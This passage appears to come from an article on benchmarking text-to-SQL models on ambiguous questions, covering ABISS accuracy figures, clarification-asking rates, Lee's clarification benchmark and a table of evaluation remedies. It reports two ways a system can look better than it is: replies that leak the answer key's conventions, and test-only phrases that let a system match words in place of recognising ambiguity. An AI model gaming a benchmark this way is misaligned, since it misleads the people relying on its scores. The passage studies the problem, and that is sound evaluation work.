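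Replies to a model's technical questions can still reveal the question writers' conventions. For example, a reply about ordering shows which order the answer key uses. This is fair if a real user would have a preference, but otherwise it only helps the model match the key.

#### What asking is worth

ABISS has two versions of each ambiguous question, with the same wording but a simulated user who means something different. A model that always guesses the more usual meaning can therefore satisfy at most one of the two users, however well it knows the conventions. Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models under three conditions, and told them each time which type of ambiguity the question had:

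| Average accuracy on ambiguous questions | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| must answer at once | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| may ask up to three questions | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| receives the intended meaning in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

After receiving a useful reply, the models scored within 3 points of their accuracy when given the meaning in advance. They lost most of their marks by not asking. When the models had to classify the questions themselves, they called about half of the ambiguous ones answerable. They asked for clarification in 15% of those cases, compared with 80% when told the correct type.

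Requiring models to ask for the intended meaning also changed their ranking. Qwen3.8-Flash scored below GPT-OSS and Nemotron when all three were given the meaning in advance, but above both when they had to ask, because it asked in 96% of conversations.

The paired design gives both meanings equal weight, which exaggerates the value of asking for clarification when most people mean the same thing. If 95 of 100 users want one interpretation, a model that assumes it will be wrong for 5 of them, but it would fail half the time in ABISS. Two experts also found faults in a sample of the questions, judging 83% of the reference queries correct and both meanings natural for 84% of the ambiguous questions.

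Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real ones, because they always know what they mean and don't give vague replies or change their minds. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, showing the alternatives at once took 35–41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question first. But the simulated user always recognised the right alternative, which a person who can't read SQL might not do.

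#### Marking the question itself

Marking only the clarifying question, without a conversation, takes less work. In Lee's benchmark, a model that receives an ambiguous task has to ask a clarifying question containing a word that distinguishes the possible meanings. A simple program can check this, but someone has to decide which tasks need clarification. Lee reviewed all the test tasks alone and later relabelled 50 of the benchmark's tasks without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on only 11 of the 15 ambiguous tasks, but on all of the other 35.

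A system can also easily learn a fixed list of ambiguous phrases. While building a system for the benchmark, Lee found that the system's vocabulary contained five phrases that matched all 16 ambiguous test tasks but appeared in none of the development questions. Lee removed them before running the test. Leaving them in would have made the system appear to recognise ambiguity when it was only matching words from the test.

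### Choosing a remedy

Clear questions or several accepted answers are best for ranking models, because the marks then don't depend on guessing what the question writers meant. Someone who wants to improve a model needs to know why it fails. Before a company gives a system to people who can't check its SQL, it also needs to know whether the system will tell them which interpretation it chose or ask them what they meant.

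| Remedy | What the score measures | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite or drop unclear questions | how well a model writes SQL for clear requests | expert time and less realistic questions | ranking |
| Accept several answers | whether an answer fits any listed interpretation | missing interpretations and wrong answers that pass | ranking on realistic questions |
| Ask for every interpretation | how many of the listed interpretations a model finds | long lists of guesses, unless extra answers lose marks | diagnosis |
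| Compare specific and open requests | whether a model can't write a query or doesn't mention the choice | artificial requests that test one choice at a time | diagnosis, and deployment where the system answers at once |
| Let the model ask | whether a model asks for what it needs and uses the reply | simulated users who reveal too much or cooperate too readily | deployment where users can reply |
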